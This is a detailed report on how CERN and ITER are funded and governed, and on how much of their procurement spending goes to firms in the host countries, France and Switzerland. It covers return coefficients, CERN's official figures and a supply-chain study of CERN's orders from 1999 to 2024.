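# Host-country share of procurement contracts and local economic returns at CERN and ITER

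## How CERN and ITER are paid for, and how a host's share is measured

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border near Geneva. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and 25 now belong to it. It builds and runs accelerators, machines that drive particles to high energies and make them collide. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider, will keep taking data until the early 2040s, according to *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*, a news item from Nikhef, the Dutch institute for subatomic physics.

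ITER is a fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in Provence. Its purpose is to show that fusion, the process that powers the Sun, could be a source of energy on Earth. It has seven members: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community.

Many countries fund CERN and ITER, which spend much of the money near their sites. France hosts both, and Switzerland co-hosts CERN. How much of the spending reaches French and Swiss firms, and how that compares with what the two countries pay, is partly a matter of accounting. It also matters politically, because people who earn a living from a project have a reason to care who runs it.

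### CERN: members pay cash and CERN does the buying

CERN's members contribute money in proportion to the size of their economies. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases the scale of contributions on each state's average net national income over the three latest years with statistics. The Council, where every member sits, can cap a state's share or reduce it in special circumstances, such as a low income per head. CERN's *Member States' Contributions* lists a total of CHF 1.23 billion for 2026. Germany pays the most, 20.4%, followed by the United Kingdom with 15.1%. France pays 13.0% (CHF 160 million) and Switzerland 3.8% (CHF 47 million), so the two hosts together pay about a sixth of the total.

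CERN pools this cash and places its own contracts. A country's payments to CERN are therefore separate from its firms' sales to CERN, and anyone can compare the two.

Each CERN member state has one vote in the Council, whatever it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states voting, and the budget needs two thirds of them. A new programme, the scale of contributions and the appointment of a Director-General need two thirds of all members, which at present means 17 of 25. New members and amendments to the Convention need unanimity. Neither host has a veto that other members lack. The Convention's provisions specific to Switzerland, as the country of CERN's seat, mostly assign duties. Switzerland had to ratify the Convention before it could enter into force, and would handle the liquidation if CERN dissolved.

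The Finance Committee, where every member is again represented, examines the budget before the Council does and approves the award of contracts. Under the terms of reference that CERN (2022) adopted, a contract award needs only a simple majority of states. If all 25 vote, that is 13 votes, and the hosts have two votes. A budget also needs the support of states that pay at least 70% of the contributions of those present and 51% of all contributions, and an abstention counts as a vote against. The reason given in an earlier CERN draft resolution, which had a threshold of two thirds, was that financial decisions should have enough support "in terms of budgetary contributions".

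On the 2026 scale, France and Switzerland could not block a budget recommendation by themselves, but France and Germany could, since together they pay 33.4%. Blocking a recommendation mainly delays the proposal rather than vetoing it. Under the Council's rules of procedure (CERN, 2023), a proposal that twice fails to win the committee's support can still go to the Council, where each member state has one vote.

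### ITER: members deliver components, and France takes part through Europe

ITER's members contribute mostly in kind. Each has a domestic agency that buys components or buildings, usually from industry, and hands them over to the ITER Organization, the international body in Provence that assembles the machine and will operate it. Members also second staff and pay some cash, which the ITER Organization uses for its own running costs and purchases. According to the European Commission, Europe's share of the construction cost is 45% and each other member's is about 9%.

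The European domestic agency is Fusion for Energy (F4E), in Barcelona. Between 2007 and 2025, according to its *Highlights 2025*, it spent €7.5 billion on contracts and agreements, passed €2.9 billion in cash to the ITER Organization and used €0.9 billion for its own administration. Most of the money comes from the EU budget. The Council of the European Union set the Euratom contribution for 2021–2027 at €5.6 billion in its *Council Decision amending Decision 2007/198/Euratom* (2021). In September 2025 the Commission proposed a further €5.8 billion for ITER up to 2032, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to increase EU support for civil nuclear research*.

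France takes part in ITER through Euratom and is not itself a member. Under the founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), Euratom is the "Host Party" and France the "Host State". France pays through the EU budget like any other EU country and makes further contributions as host. It supplied and prepared the site, adapted roads for oversized components and will dismantle the reactor, using a fund that the ITER Organization is to build up during operation. The ITER Organization's *ITER in France* puts the contribution of regional and local governments at €467 million. ITER's cost sharing therefore has no separate French share comparable to the 13.0% at CERN, so any such figure has to be calculated.

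Switzerland hosts no part of ITER, but its access to the contracts has depended on its membership of F4E. It took part from 2014 to 2020 and rejoined on 1 January 2026, so Swiss suppliers can bid again (ITER Organization, *Switzerland rejoins ITER*, 2025).

The ITER Council must agree unanimously on the biggest questions, including the choice of Director-General, the total budget, the division of costs, new members and treaty amendments. On most other matters, including the annual budget, it seeks consensus. If that fails, it votes, with weights that reflect members' contributions, which favours Europe. Moving a package of components from one member to another requires the consent of the members concerned, so a majority cannot take away work a member already has.

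ITER Council decisions on safety, licensing and environmental protection require the agreement of the Host Party, which is Euratom, not France. But the ITER Organization must follow French rules on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing. It also needs French permits to build and operate, and the members cannot overrule French regulators by vote. However, the Host Party is the only member that may not withdraw, so Europe cannot threaten to leave.

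France's formal vote on ITER is one level down, in the F4E Governing Board. In the statutes as consolidated on EUR-Lex (2021), France has five votes, the same as Germany, Italy and Euratom; Spain and Poland have three each and Switzerland two. The votes total 72, including five for the United Kingdom, which F4E has treated as a third country since 2021. Without those five, France has 5 of 67 votes, or 7.5%. The weights have little connection to funding, because members' dues cover at most a tenth of F4E's administrative costs.

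France, as ITER's host state, has a seat by right on the small Bureau that prepares the board's decisions, alongside Euratom and the committee chairs. Bureau members must act in the general interest of F4E. The seat lets France see the agenda early and help shape it, but gives it no additional vote. A separate committee advises F4E's Director on the award of contracts. The board picks its members for their expertise, and they may not take instructions from anyone.

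### The return coefficient

The usual way to compare what a country gets with what it pays is the return coefficient:

return coefficient = (country's share of contract value) ÷ (country's share of contributions)

If a country pays 10% of the contributions and its firms win 15% of the contracts by value, its coefficient is 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5. At 1.0 the two shares are equal, which is what advocates of fair return (*juste retour*) want for every member.

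Because the coefficient compares shares, a country can score above 1.0 and still receive less in contracts than it contributes. Suppose the laboratory in the example collects 1,000 million and places 400 million in contracts, with the rest going on salaries and other costs. The country pays 100 million and its firms win 60 million. If all contracts stay among the members, a coefficient above 1.0 for one country also means an average below 1.0 for the others. Here the others pay 90% and win 85%, an average of 0.94. The coefficient varies widely for small contributors. A state that contributes 0.5% and wins a single order worth 2% of the year's contract total has a coefficient of 4.0.

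The choice of numerator matters more. Suppose the invented country is the host, and its 60 million in orders consists of a 24 million building contract that the laboratory pays in three equal yearly instalments, 20 million of electronics sold by a local dealer but made in another member state, and 16 million of other goods and services, paid at once. The laboratory's total payments that year are also 400 million.

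| What counts as the host's return | Amount (million) | Share of 400 million | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, by the seller's country | 60 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Payments in the year, by the seller's country | 44 | 11% | 1.1 |
| Orders, by country of origin | 40 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Value added in the host country | 36 | 9% | 0.9 |

Payments are lower than orders because only 8 million of the building contract is due in the first year. Counting by country of origin excludes the dealer's imported electronics. Measuring value added requires tracing more of the spending. The dealer keeps 2 million of its 20 million. The builder buys 6 million of steel and machinery abroad, which leaves 18 million in the country, and the other sellers leave 12 million after their imports. Host workshops also sell 4 million of parts to foreign firms that won contracts, which brings total value added to 36 million.

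Depending on the measure used, the same purchases have shown the host gaining clearly or losing slightly. Corrections can also raise the host's figure. In a year with few new orders, payments on old ones would increase it. A foreign construction company that hires local subcontractors also adds to the host's value added, even though its contract is counted for another country.

Measures also differ in how far beyond the original contracts they trace the spending. Fusion for Energy cites a study in which nearly €5.6 billion of its spending generated €5.95 billion in gross value added. Value added along a contract's whole supply chain cannot exceed the contract price, so the total must also include other effects, such as workers spending their wages or firms winning new business later. Unlike a count of orders, such estimates depend on a model of the economy.

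The best version depends on the use. Value added comes closest to what a country or region earns. Orders may be a better guide for politics, because the firm that signs a contract knows what it stands to lose, while a supplier three steps down the chain may not know that its valves end up in an accelerator. CERN's official coefficients also depend on choices of this kind, including the choice to leave out utilities such as electricity.

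Each ITER member buys its own in-kind contribution and can place the orders with its own industry, so comparing members such as Europe and Japan shows little beyond the division of costs they agreed at the start. It is more informative to look within Europe and measure how much of F4E's contract value, and of the ITER Organization's own purchases, goes to French firms.

### What a host constituency might want

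A coefficient of 1.5 describes money, but it doesn't show what the recipients do about it politically. In this report, a project's "host constituency" means the firms, local governments, agencies and politicians who gain from its spending in the host state. They could want to keep the project funded, keep its contracts local, or control it, that is, have the power to decide or block its budget, programme, rules or leadership against the wishes of other members. They can have one of these aims without the others, and each aim should leave different evidence.

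A constituency that wants funding will press its government to vote for budgets, oppose cuts, offer money beyond the normal contribution and back a successor when the current machine nears its end. The €467 million from local governments around ITER is an example. A constituency that wants local contracts is likely to complain about procurement rules that favour firms from elsewhere and to support organisations that connect local suppliers with the project. Provence already has such an organisation, the ITER Industrial Committee, which the ITER Organization says works to "optimize economic consequences for the region".

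Showing that a host wants control requires stricter evidence, because a host that is only defending its contracts can look as if it wants to be in charge. The signs would be demands for extra votes or a permanent claim to the top post, or the use of permits, land or host payments to force a decision about the programme that most members oppose. Withholding a permit until the other members changed the research programme would count, but a regulator halting work over a safety defect would not. The strongest evidence is a record of what a host chose when it had to decide, for instance, between more say and more contracts.

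Hosts' offers, their demands in return and the rule changes that followed are better evidence of their influence than voting records. Voting records will not settle the question because CERN's Finance Committee aims for consensus and keeps its papers confidential by default, and the CERN Council holds its elections by secret ballot. The ITER Council also votes only when consensus fails. If a host got its way through private conversations, the minutes would not show it.

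*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, offers a reason to expect some of this conduct more than the rest. Olson argued that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. A political favour benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to obtain it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is weakest where one member's own gain exceeds the cost of the whole effort. Suppose a campaign costs €1 million and preserves contracts that will earn five local firms €10 million each. Any of the five would pay for the whole campaign if necessary. If the same contracts cost 300 million taxpayers in other countries €50 million, each loses about 17 cents, too little to justify even writing a letter of protest.

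This predicts lobbying for local contracts most directly, because the gain goes to a few identifiable firms. It predicts lobbying for the project's survival almost as strongly, because without the project there are no contracts. It gives less reason to expect lobbying for control, because the right to choose CERN's Director-General is worth little to a cleaning or construction firm, and any prestige is spread over the whole country. Trying to take control is also risky for firms that depend on the budget, because other members could withdraw. A member of CERN can leave at the end of the financial year after it gives notice, and its contributions then end. ITER's members other than Euratom can also withdraw, though they still owe their share of the construction cost.

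Olson's argument is limited here because it concerns who organises, not who wins, and it applies equally to a magnet maker in Italy and a builder in Provence. It also leaves out what a state may want for its own reasons, whatever its firms think. It does allow for one route to control, because some decisions about a programme are also decisions about local construction. If the next machine requires years of tunnelling near Geneva, a tunnelling firm has good reason to care how the Council decides.

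## CERN's official return figures for France, Switzerland and other members

CERN calculates return coefficients for its members every year, and Switzerland's are far higher than those of any other large contributor. France looks only slightly favoured in supplies, the category that members discuss most. It does much better in on-site services, and better still in utilities, which CERN leaves out of the calculation.

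### What CERN counts

The current definition, given in CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025*, uses a country's shares of supplies and of contributions over four calendar years, so the coefficients that apply from March 2026 to February 2027 cover 2022 to 2025. CERN calculates a separate coefficient for on-site services in the same way. A member counts as well balanced if it reaches 1.0 for supplies and 0.4 for services.

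The supplies coefficient leaves out:

- on-site services, which have their own coefficient
- utilities
- anything bought with external funds, meaning money other than members' contributions
- anything whose country of origin is not a member
- orders below CHF 2,000

The same exclusions apply to services, except for the limit on small orders. That limit, which was CHF 1,000 until 2024, hardly matters. In *Proposed changes to the Procurement Rules* (2024), Cristina Lara, CERN's head of procurement, put all orders between CHF 1,000 and CHF 2,000 in 2023 at CHF 4.8 million, less than 2% of supplies.

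CERN's "supplies" category includes new buildings, software, consultancy and any service that a contractor performs away from the CERN site. Only multi-year contracts for continuous work on the site, such as cleaning, painting, transport and the maintenance of cooling systems, count as services. In a breakdown that CERN (2024) dated to 2023, civil engineering, building and technical services accounted for CHF 81.7 million of the CHF 254 million in supplies. About a third of the category is therefore the kind of work that often has to be done near Geneva.

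The country of origin for goods is where a firm makes or last substantially transforms them. Horridge (2018), in *ILO Training Day*, explained the rule to industrial liaison officers, who help their countries' firms sell to CERN. If a company assembles computers in Poland, they count as Polish even when the parts come from Taiwan or China. If it only imports finished computers, they count for the country that shipped them. Credit for an order with large components can be split between countries. For a cooling plant that a contractor assembles in Denmark around French compressors, Horridge suggested crediting perhaps 60% to Denmark and 40% to France.

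Under the procurement rules that CERN (2017) adopted, on-site services and civil engineering instead count toward the country where the bidder is established, wherever the staff live.

CERN calculates each country's return coefficient from payments rather than orders (Lara, 2024, *Report on Procurement for 2023*). Each payment stays in the average for four years, so one large contract can raise a country's coefficient long after its firms have stopped winning new work.

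The label "well balanced" has a second meaning for associate members, which include Ukraine, Lithuania and Croatia. When a country's contracts and personnel spending together equal its contribution, it reaches its "ceiling". CERN can then place no more orders there that year and classes the country as well balanced, whatever its coefficient. Ukraine's coefficient was only 0.27 for 2020–23, according to CERN's *Guidelines for Limited Tendering*, but it has since reached its ceiling and is now classed as well balanced, like Switzerland.

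### Coefficients since 2014

The latest complete country table available covers 2019–22. The figures below come from Anders Unnervik's presentations in *Report on Procurement during the period 1 January to 31 December 2017* (2018) and *Report on Procurement during the period 1 January to 31 December 2022* (2023). Unnervik headed CERN's procurement service in 2018.

| Country | Supplies, 2014–17 | Supplies, 2019–22 | On-site services, 2014–17 | On-site services, 2019–22 |
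|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 4.40 | 5.06 | 7.47 | 9.89 |
| France | 1.19 | 1.25 | 2.85 | 2.52 |
| Germany | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| United Kingdom | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 1.33 | 1.31 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Spain | 1.02 | 0.71 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| Netherlands | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Poland | 1.23 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Denmark | 0.64 | 0.36 | 3.03 | 2.96 |
| Hungary | 3.64 | 1.41 | 0 | – |

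Switzerland had the highest coefficient in both categories and both periods, and its lead grew. France ranked seventh in supplies in 2014–17, behind Italy, Poland and the Czech Republic among others, and was still behind Italy in 2019–22. Countries that don't host CERN can evidently also reach 1.2 or 1.3 in supplies.

Distance matters far more for services. Eighteen of the 30 members and associates in the 2014–17 table had a coefficient of zero, and Germany, the largest contributor, received about an eighth of its proportional share. Besides the two hosts, only Denmark and Spain had coefficients above 1.0 in either period.

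Evidence since 2022 is less complete. According to the tendering guidelines, the coefficient for supplies in 2020–23 was 0.50 for the United Kingdom and 0.42 for Denmark. For 2022–25, the annual report lists only Norway and Israel with coefficients below 0.4. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* for March 2026 to February 2027 lists seven full members as well balanced for supplies: France, Switzerland, Italy, Spain, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Estonia. It lists Germany and the United Kingdom as poorly balanced.

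For services, the same list classes France, Switzerland, Denmark, Spain and Slovakia as well balanced. The United Kingdom appears under both headings, so its status is unclear from the list. Its return of 0.44 in 2019–22 was just above the target. These lists also show the host countries' returns only roughly, because a country at 1.0 and a country at 5.0 get the same label.

Figures from before 2017 are not comparable with the ones in the table. CERN put France's coefficient for supplies at 1.88 for 2010–13 and 1.57 for 2014, and Switzerland's at 4.50 and 3.73. Most of France's apparent decline since 2014 probably comes from a change of method in 2017, when CERN made utilities a separate category and left them out of the coefficient. In 2014, French firms had CHF 78.8 million in supplies, of which CHF 35.2 million fell under "electrical engineering and energy". If that category included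 electricity, as its name and size suggest, the new method would have lowered France's coefficient even if French firms' orders had stayed the same.

The 2017 change also removed goods from outside the membership from the total. These goods had made up 11% of supplies in 2014, and more than half of them came from the United States. While they were included, the average member's return could not reach 1.0, and CERN's target for 2014 was 0.91.

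### Why Switzerland's coefficient is so high

The return coefficient measures a country's sales to CERN relative to its contribution, so Switzerland's 5.06 does not mean that Swiss firms receive four times as much as French ones. In 2014, French firms sold CERN CHF 78.8 million in supplies, Swiss firms CHF 44.4 million and German firms CHF 38.8 million, and their countries' coefficients were 1.57, 3.73 and 0.59 respectively. France sold nearly twice as much as Switzerland but had less than half its coefficient because it contributed several times as much to CERN.

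Multiplying a country's coefficient by its share of contributions gives its approximate share of the contracts. On the 2026 scale, Switzerland pays 3.8% of contributions, so its supplies coefficient of 5.06 for 2019–22 corresponds to about 19% of supplies. Germany pays 20.4%, so its coefficient of 0.91 also corresponds to about 19%. The two countries sold CERN roughly the same amount of supplies, and nearly all the difference between their coefficients comes from their contributions. If Switzerland had sold the same amount but contributed as much as France, its coefficient would have been about 1.5.

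The shares are approximate because contributions have changed since 2019–22. But doing the sum for all 25 members accounts for 98% of supplies and 97% of services, so the error is probably small. The results for the largest suppliers are:

| Country | Share of contributions, 2026 | Share of supplies, 2019–22 | Share of on-site services, 2019–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 3.8% | 19% | 37% |
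| France | 13.0% | 16% | 33% |
| Germany | 20.4% | 19% | 2% |
| Italy | 9.6% | 13% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 15.1% | 6% | 7% |
| Spain | 7.0% | 5% | 9% |

France and Switzerland together pay about 17% of contributions to CERN and received about 35% of its spending on supplies and 70% of its spending on services. Treated as one country, they would have had return coefficients of 2.1 for supplies and 4.2 for services.

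A smaller contribution also raises a country's maximum possible coefficient. If French firms won every contract, France's coefficient would be 7.7 (100% ÷ 13.0%). Switzerland's coefficient for services is higher, at 9.89, even though Swiss firms won little more than a third of the contracts.

Return coefficients tend to swing for small contributors such as Estonia, which pays about CHF 2 million a year. Estonia's coefficient rose from 0.44 in 2021, on sales of CHF 82,000, to 2.16 in 2023, on sales of CHF 564,000, according to CERN's *ILO perspective* (2025). Five contracts provided practically all of its return in 2024. Switzerland's coefficient is much steadier because it is based on tens of millions of francs a year across many kinds of purchase.

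Contributions follow national income, so Switzerland's coefficient of 5 means that Swiss firms sell CERN about five times as much as the size of the Swiss economy would predict. This ratio is the right measure of whether the arrangement is fair to taxpayers in other member states. The value of contracts in francs is a better guide to the political weight of CERN's suppliers, and France and Switzerland have similar totals for both supplies and services.

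Construction does not fully explain the Swiss result either. Unnervik broke down the 2017 supplies coefficients by CERN department. Switzerland's coefficient was 7.37 in the department that manages the site and buildings, as one would expect from local builders, but it was also 3.14 in the technology department and 2.77 in information technology. Its lowest, in the department that runs the particle beams, was 1.59. France's coefficients were between 1.08 and 1.82 in most departments but 0.31 in information technology.

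Personal contact may be part of the reason. In 2022 Hungary's liaison officer collected comments from Hungarian companies, which thought that personal networks and earlier work with CERN mattered most for low-value direct orders. Barna (2022), in *Industrial Liaison and Technology Transfer*, also linked Hungary's few orders of this kind to its few staff at CERN. A workshop half an hour from the site can build such relationships much more easily than one in Budapest. However, these companies were losing out, and CERN's coefficients cannot test their view because they do not separate the effect of distance from that of price or quality.

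The hosts have sometimes paid more than their ordinary share, which lowers their coefficients. For 2014, CERN counted special contributions from France and Switzerland, but not France's contributions in kind, and it published no amounts alongside the coefficients. For example, if Switzerland paid a tenth more than its normal contribution, its supplies coefficient would fall from 5.06 to about 4.6. Giving a building of the same value would not change a host's coefficient, so the 2014 coefficients overstate the hosts' return to the extent that they leave out contributions in kind. CERN's current definition mentions only a country's percentage contribution to the budget.

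### A data centre in Budapest and a Danish contractor at CERN

Hungary and Denmark are far from Geneva but had coefficients as high as a host country's, for quite different reasons. Hungary's was 3.64 for supplies in 2014–17, and Denmark's was about 3 for services in both periods.

Hungary's return on supplies in 2017 came mainly from computing. Its overall coefficient was 5.26, but its coefficient for CERN's information technology department was 36.84. Weighting each department's coefficient by that department's spending shows that IT purchases made up about 85% of Hungary's supplies. Without them, its overall coefficient would have been about 0.8.

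The main contract was for a data centre. In 2012, after a competitive tender, CERN chose the Wigner Research Centre for Physics in Budapest to host an extension of its own data centre. The contract ran to the end of 2015, with up to four one-year extensions (CERN Courier, *Hungary to host extension to CERN data centre*, 2012). Although it lasted for years, it counted as a supply because the work took place in Budapest. Barna, who works at the Wigner Centre, identified it as the source of Hungary's return up to 2020. Two older orders for electrical equipment also contributed.

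Little replaced the data centre contract after it ended. Barna reported in 2022 that Hungary's sales had fallen sevenfold in five years and that its firms had won none of the 16 tenders they entered. Hungary was still officially well balanced because the average included earlier years. According to CERN's *Selection and Adjudication Criteria*, it had lost that status by June 2024, and it has not regained it for supplies.

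Computing also raised the 2017 coefficients of Bulgaria and Poland, to 3.26 and 1.87. IT purchases made up nearly 90% of Bulgaria's return and about two thirds of Poland's. These coefficients may be a weaker measure of local earnings than Hungary's, because a data centre needs a building, staff and electricity in the country. When a factory assembles computers from Asian components, CERN can credit the full price to the country of assembly even though most of the value added arises elsewhere. Bulgaria's coefficient fell to 0.25 in 2019–22, and the country is now well balanced again, so a single four-year figure is a poor guide to any small member.

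Denmark's result is harder to trace because CERN's country tables do not name contractors. Its coefficient of 2.96 corresponds to about 5.5% of on-site services. At 2023 spending levels, that would be about CHF 7 million a year, which could come from one or two contracts.

ISS, a facilities company headquartered in Denmark, is an obvious candidate for the firm behind the Danish figure. It has worked at CERN for decades. CERN's *At the service of cutting-edge research*, an undated article republished from the company's magazine, described about 100 ISS employees there, who ran the stores, the post, the hostels and a transport service. But FMLink's *International laboratory CERN chooses ISS for grounds maintenance services* (2013) named the Swiss branch of ISS as the contractor. CERN assigns contracts to countries by where the bidder is established, so a contract with a Swiss company would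 count for Switzerland even if its owners were Danish. Either a Danish company in the group held other contracts or the Danish figure belongs to a different firm, but neither explanation has been publicly confirmed.

CERN counts a contract as an on-site service only if the contractor performs it at CERN, so Denmark's coefficient reflects work on the French-Swiss border by a firm established in Denmark. Spanish and British contractors, who together held about 16% of on-site services, also did that work at CERN. Some of these contractors' employees may come from abroad temporarily, and profits may go to the parent company, but people who clean buildings or drive shuttles every day have to live within commuting distance. The hosts' 70% share of on-site services therefore understates how much of this spending becomes local wages.

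CERN's lower target for services already allows for such concentration in the host countries. The members other than France and Switzerland pay about 83% of contributions. If each had a coefficient of exactly 0.4, they would hold 33% of the contracts and leave 67% to the hosts, close to the actual 70%. But most of the non-hosts' share goes to Spain, the United Kingdom and Denmark, and most members receive almost nothing.

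### What the coefficients leave out

Electricity is the largest omission from France's return. Unnervik's 2018 presentation lists CERN's utility payments for 2017, with CHF 52.3 million going to French suppliers, CHF 8.7 million to Swiss ones and none to suppliers elsewhere. Of the French total, CHF 47.6 million went to the power company EDF and CHF 3.6 million to RTE, which runs the French high-voltage grid. Geneva's public utility SIG received about CHF 6 million for supplying most of the gas and water, and Swisscom received CHF 1.2 million for mobile telephony.

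CERN paid French utilities more than it spent on all supplies from France in the same year, which comes to roughly CHF 36 million on the present contribution scale. These payments count towards CERN's spending in France, but they are a weaker measure of what France gains. CERN bought much of its power through ARENH, a French scheme that gave it access to nuclear electricity at stable, subsidised prices. EDF might have earned more by selling the same power on the open market. The scheme has now ended, so future payments may be closer to the electricity's market value.

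CERN has some reason to leave utilities out of a figure it uses to compare members, since a Finnish company could not supply Geneva's water under any tender rules. But the exclusion affects France and Switzerland, which have the most to gain as hosts, and it affects France more. CERN also calculates an overall coefficient that includes utilities, but most discussion is based on the supplies coefficient.

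Christopher Hartley, who heads the department responsible for procurement, told the liaison officers that the return coefficient for supplies covered only CHF 269 million in 2023, or 22% of CERN's budget, even with construction included. He also said in *Considerations on Holistic View of Return* that local suppliers very heavily dominate civil engineering, on-site services and utilities.

The coefficients support this for services, and the 2017 list supports it for utilities. The evidence on construction is mixed. When CERN held a forum for construction firms in 2023, 34 of the 48 companies that attended in person were French or Swiss, which Lara attributed to the nature of the work. A similar online event for makers of electronic circuit boards drew four participants from France and none from Switzerland.

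However, host-country firms do not automatically win CERN's large building contracts. In 2014, French and Swiss firms received only CHF 19.5 million of the CHF 53.8 million that CERN spent on civil engineering and buildings, while Italian firms received CHF 17.1 million and Spanish firms CHF 12.1 million. One large project could account for this split, and the figures do not show how much work the Italian and Spanish contractors passed on to local subcontractors.

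The return figures also exclude purchases made with external funds. Universities and research institutes pay for most of the equipment in CERN's particle detectors, and CERN often buys it for them. In these cases, an experiment can require at least half of a purchase to come from the country that provides the money. If the figures included these orders, they would partly measure countries' spending on their own suppliers.

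CERN's purchases totalled CHF 633 million in 2025. Supplies appear to have accounted for CHF 295.8 million (46.7%) and on-site services for CHF 139 million (22%). The remaining CHF 198.2 million went on utilities, the LHC experiments and other externally funded purchases. More than half of CERN's purchases were therefore outside the supplies coefficient. The hosts gain most from spending on services, which CERN expects to rise significantly during the long shutdown for the LHC upgrade because of the maintenance, electrical work and transport involved.

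A rough total for the hosts is possible with Hartley's spending figures for 2023, the shares of supplies and services from 2019–22, and the division of utilities from 2017:

| Purchases | CERN's spending, 2023 (CHF million) | To French firms (CHF million) | To Swiss firms (CHF million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies | 269 | 44 | 51 |
| On-site services | 134 | 44 | 50 |
| Utilities | 78 | 67 | 11 |
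| Total | 481 | 155 | 112 |

French firms received about 32% of CERN's combined purchases of supplies, services and utilities, and Swiss firms about 23%, which gives return coefficients of 2.5 and 6.2 respectively. Including services and utilities doubles France's official figure for supplies but raises Switzerland's by only about a fifth. The total combines figures from different years, and the amounts for supplies are probably a little high because CERN's spending includes some goods from non-members, but the general result would hold even if the errors were fairly large.

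The differences between countries are larger when sales are compared with contributions. Switzerland pays CHF 47 million a year, and its firms sell CERN more than twice that amount. French firms sell around CHF 155 million, close to France's contribution of CHF 160 million. By the same method, German firms sell about CHF 53 million, while Germany pays CHF 252 million. The sales figures do not measure profits or value added, and they exclude the pay of CERN's staff, much of which also stays in the region.

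Supplies make up less than a third of what CERN pays French firms. Even if other members brought France's supplies coefficient down to 1.0, French firms would lose only about CHF 9 million a year, or 6% of that total.

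## CERN orders traced through supply chains, 1999 to 2024

CERN's official coefficients credit each purchase only to the country that supplied it, but other countries may also earn from the order. A Swiss contractor, for example, may spend half the price on German parts, and the German supplier may buy its circuit boards in China. In *The Global Value Chains of CERN Procurement*, Streicher and Gabelberger (2025) traced 26 years of CERN's orders through such chains. They found that France and Switzerland, which paid 18% of the contributions, won 54% of the contracts but received 39% of the resulting economic effects.

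The two economists work at WIFO, the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, and CERN commissioned their study. A journal version, *The Global Value Chains of CERN Procurement*, came out in May 2026. They conclude that CERN has good reason to seek more member countries, which suits CERN's interests. But they are open about the host countries' large share of the effects, which they call "contentious though well-known".

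### What the study counts

The data cover every order for supplies and services from 1999 to 2024. CERN placed 40,000 to 90,000 orders a year, together worth between CHF 350 million and more than CHF 900 million. The data include electricity, goods from outside the membership and purchases that the experiments paid for, all of which CERN leaves out of its return coefficients. They also include equipment that members gave to projects run by CERN, but not equipment given to the experiments. Streicher and Gabelberger therefore warn against comparing their country shares with those in CERN's procurement reports.

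Another difference may matter more for Switzerland. CERN credits goods to their country of origin, while WIFO used the contractor's nationality, so a Japanese oscilloscope bought from a dealer in Zurich counts as a Swiss electronics sale in WIFO's data.

CERN also has its own product codes, which an economic model cannot use. Streicher and Gabelberger had ChatGPT match them to the European Union's standard product classes, then checked and corrected the matches by hand. The model uses broad classes, in which spacecraft and bicycles both count as "other vehicles". It therefore treats a component built specially for an accelerator like an ordinary product of the same industry.

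### How the model follows an order

An input-output model is a table showing how much each industry in each country buys from every other industry, at home and abroad, to produce one franc's worth of output. The rest of the franc is value added.

Suppose a firm in Geneva sells CERN a control cabinet for CHF 100,000. It keeps 40,000 for wages, depreciation and profit, which is the direct effect, and spends 60,000 on parts from Germany. The German supplier keeps 25,000 and buys circuit boards for 35,000 from China, where the manufacturer pays for copper and chemicals. The value added at all these suppliers is the indirect effect. Each round of purchases is smaller than the last, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the price of the cabinet, apart from taxes.

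In mathematical terms, let *f* be the list of orders by product and country, *A* the table of inputs needed per franc of output, and *v* the value added per franc of output. Then:

direct effects = *v* · *f*

direct and indirect effects = *v* · (*f* + *Af* + *A*²*f* + …) = *v* · (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and each further power of *A* takes the calculation one step down the supply chain. This calculation is the core of WIFO's model, ADAGIO, which also has equations for prices, wages and consumption. Streicher and Gabelberger gave the model a separate set of trade tables for nearly every year, so that an order from 2003 follows the supply chains of 2003. The tables do not show Israel and Serbia separately, so these two members have no results of their own.

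CERN's orders averaged CHF 573 million a year. Contractors added CHF 217 million of value and their suppliers another CHF 320 million, for a total of CHF 537 million. The remaining CHF 36 million is probably mostly taxes on products, which do not count as value added. Induced effects, which come from further spending, bring total value added to CHF 681 million. On average, CHF 100 of orders led to CHF 38 of value added at the contractor, CHF 56 at its suppliers and CHF 25 through induced effects.

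It is not quite clear what the last figure includes. Streicher and Gabelberger describe two kinds of induced spending, by employees who spend their wages and by firms that replace worn-out equipment, and say they include only the second. But Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities*, a broader study for CERN that reports WIFO's results, link the induced effects to the suppliers' employees and household spending. The numbers fit replacement investment better. To get from 537 to 681 million, each franc of value added has to lead to about 21 centimes more, which is roughly the share rich economies set aside for worn-out capital. Household spending would have added far more, because households spend most of their wages. If the figure does reflect replacement investment, the totals leave out most of what a contractor's staff spend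 in shops around Geneva.

The model works at the level of whole countries, so it assumes that a builder next to CERN buys its inputs like an average French or Swiss builder. It also doesn't estimate what would have happened without CERN. Some of the electricians working there would have found other jobs, and governments could have spent their contributions on something else. The results therefore show where the money went, and each country's net gain is probably smaller than the amounts traced.

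### What each country pays and receives

The shares below are averages for 1999 to 2024, in per cent.

| Country | Contributions | Contracts | Direct effects | Direct and indirect effects | All effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 14.7 | 28.9 | 30.1 | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| Switzerland | 3.6 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 18.6 | 16.5 |
| Germany | 20.5 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| United Kingdom | 15.4 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
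| Italy | 11.1 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| United States | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
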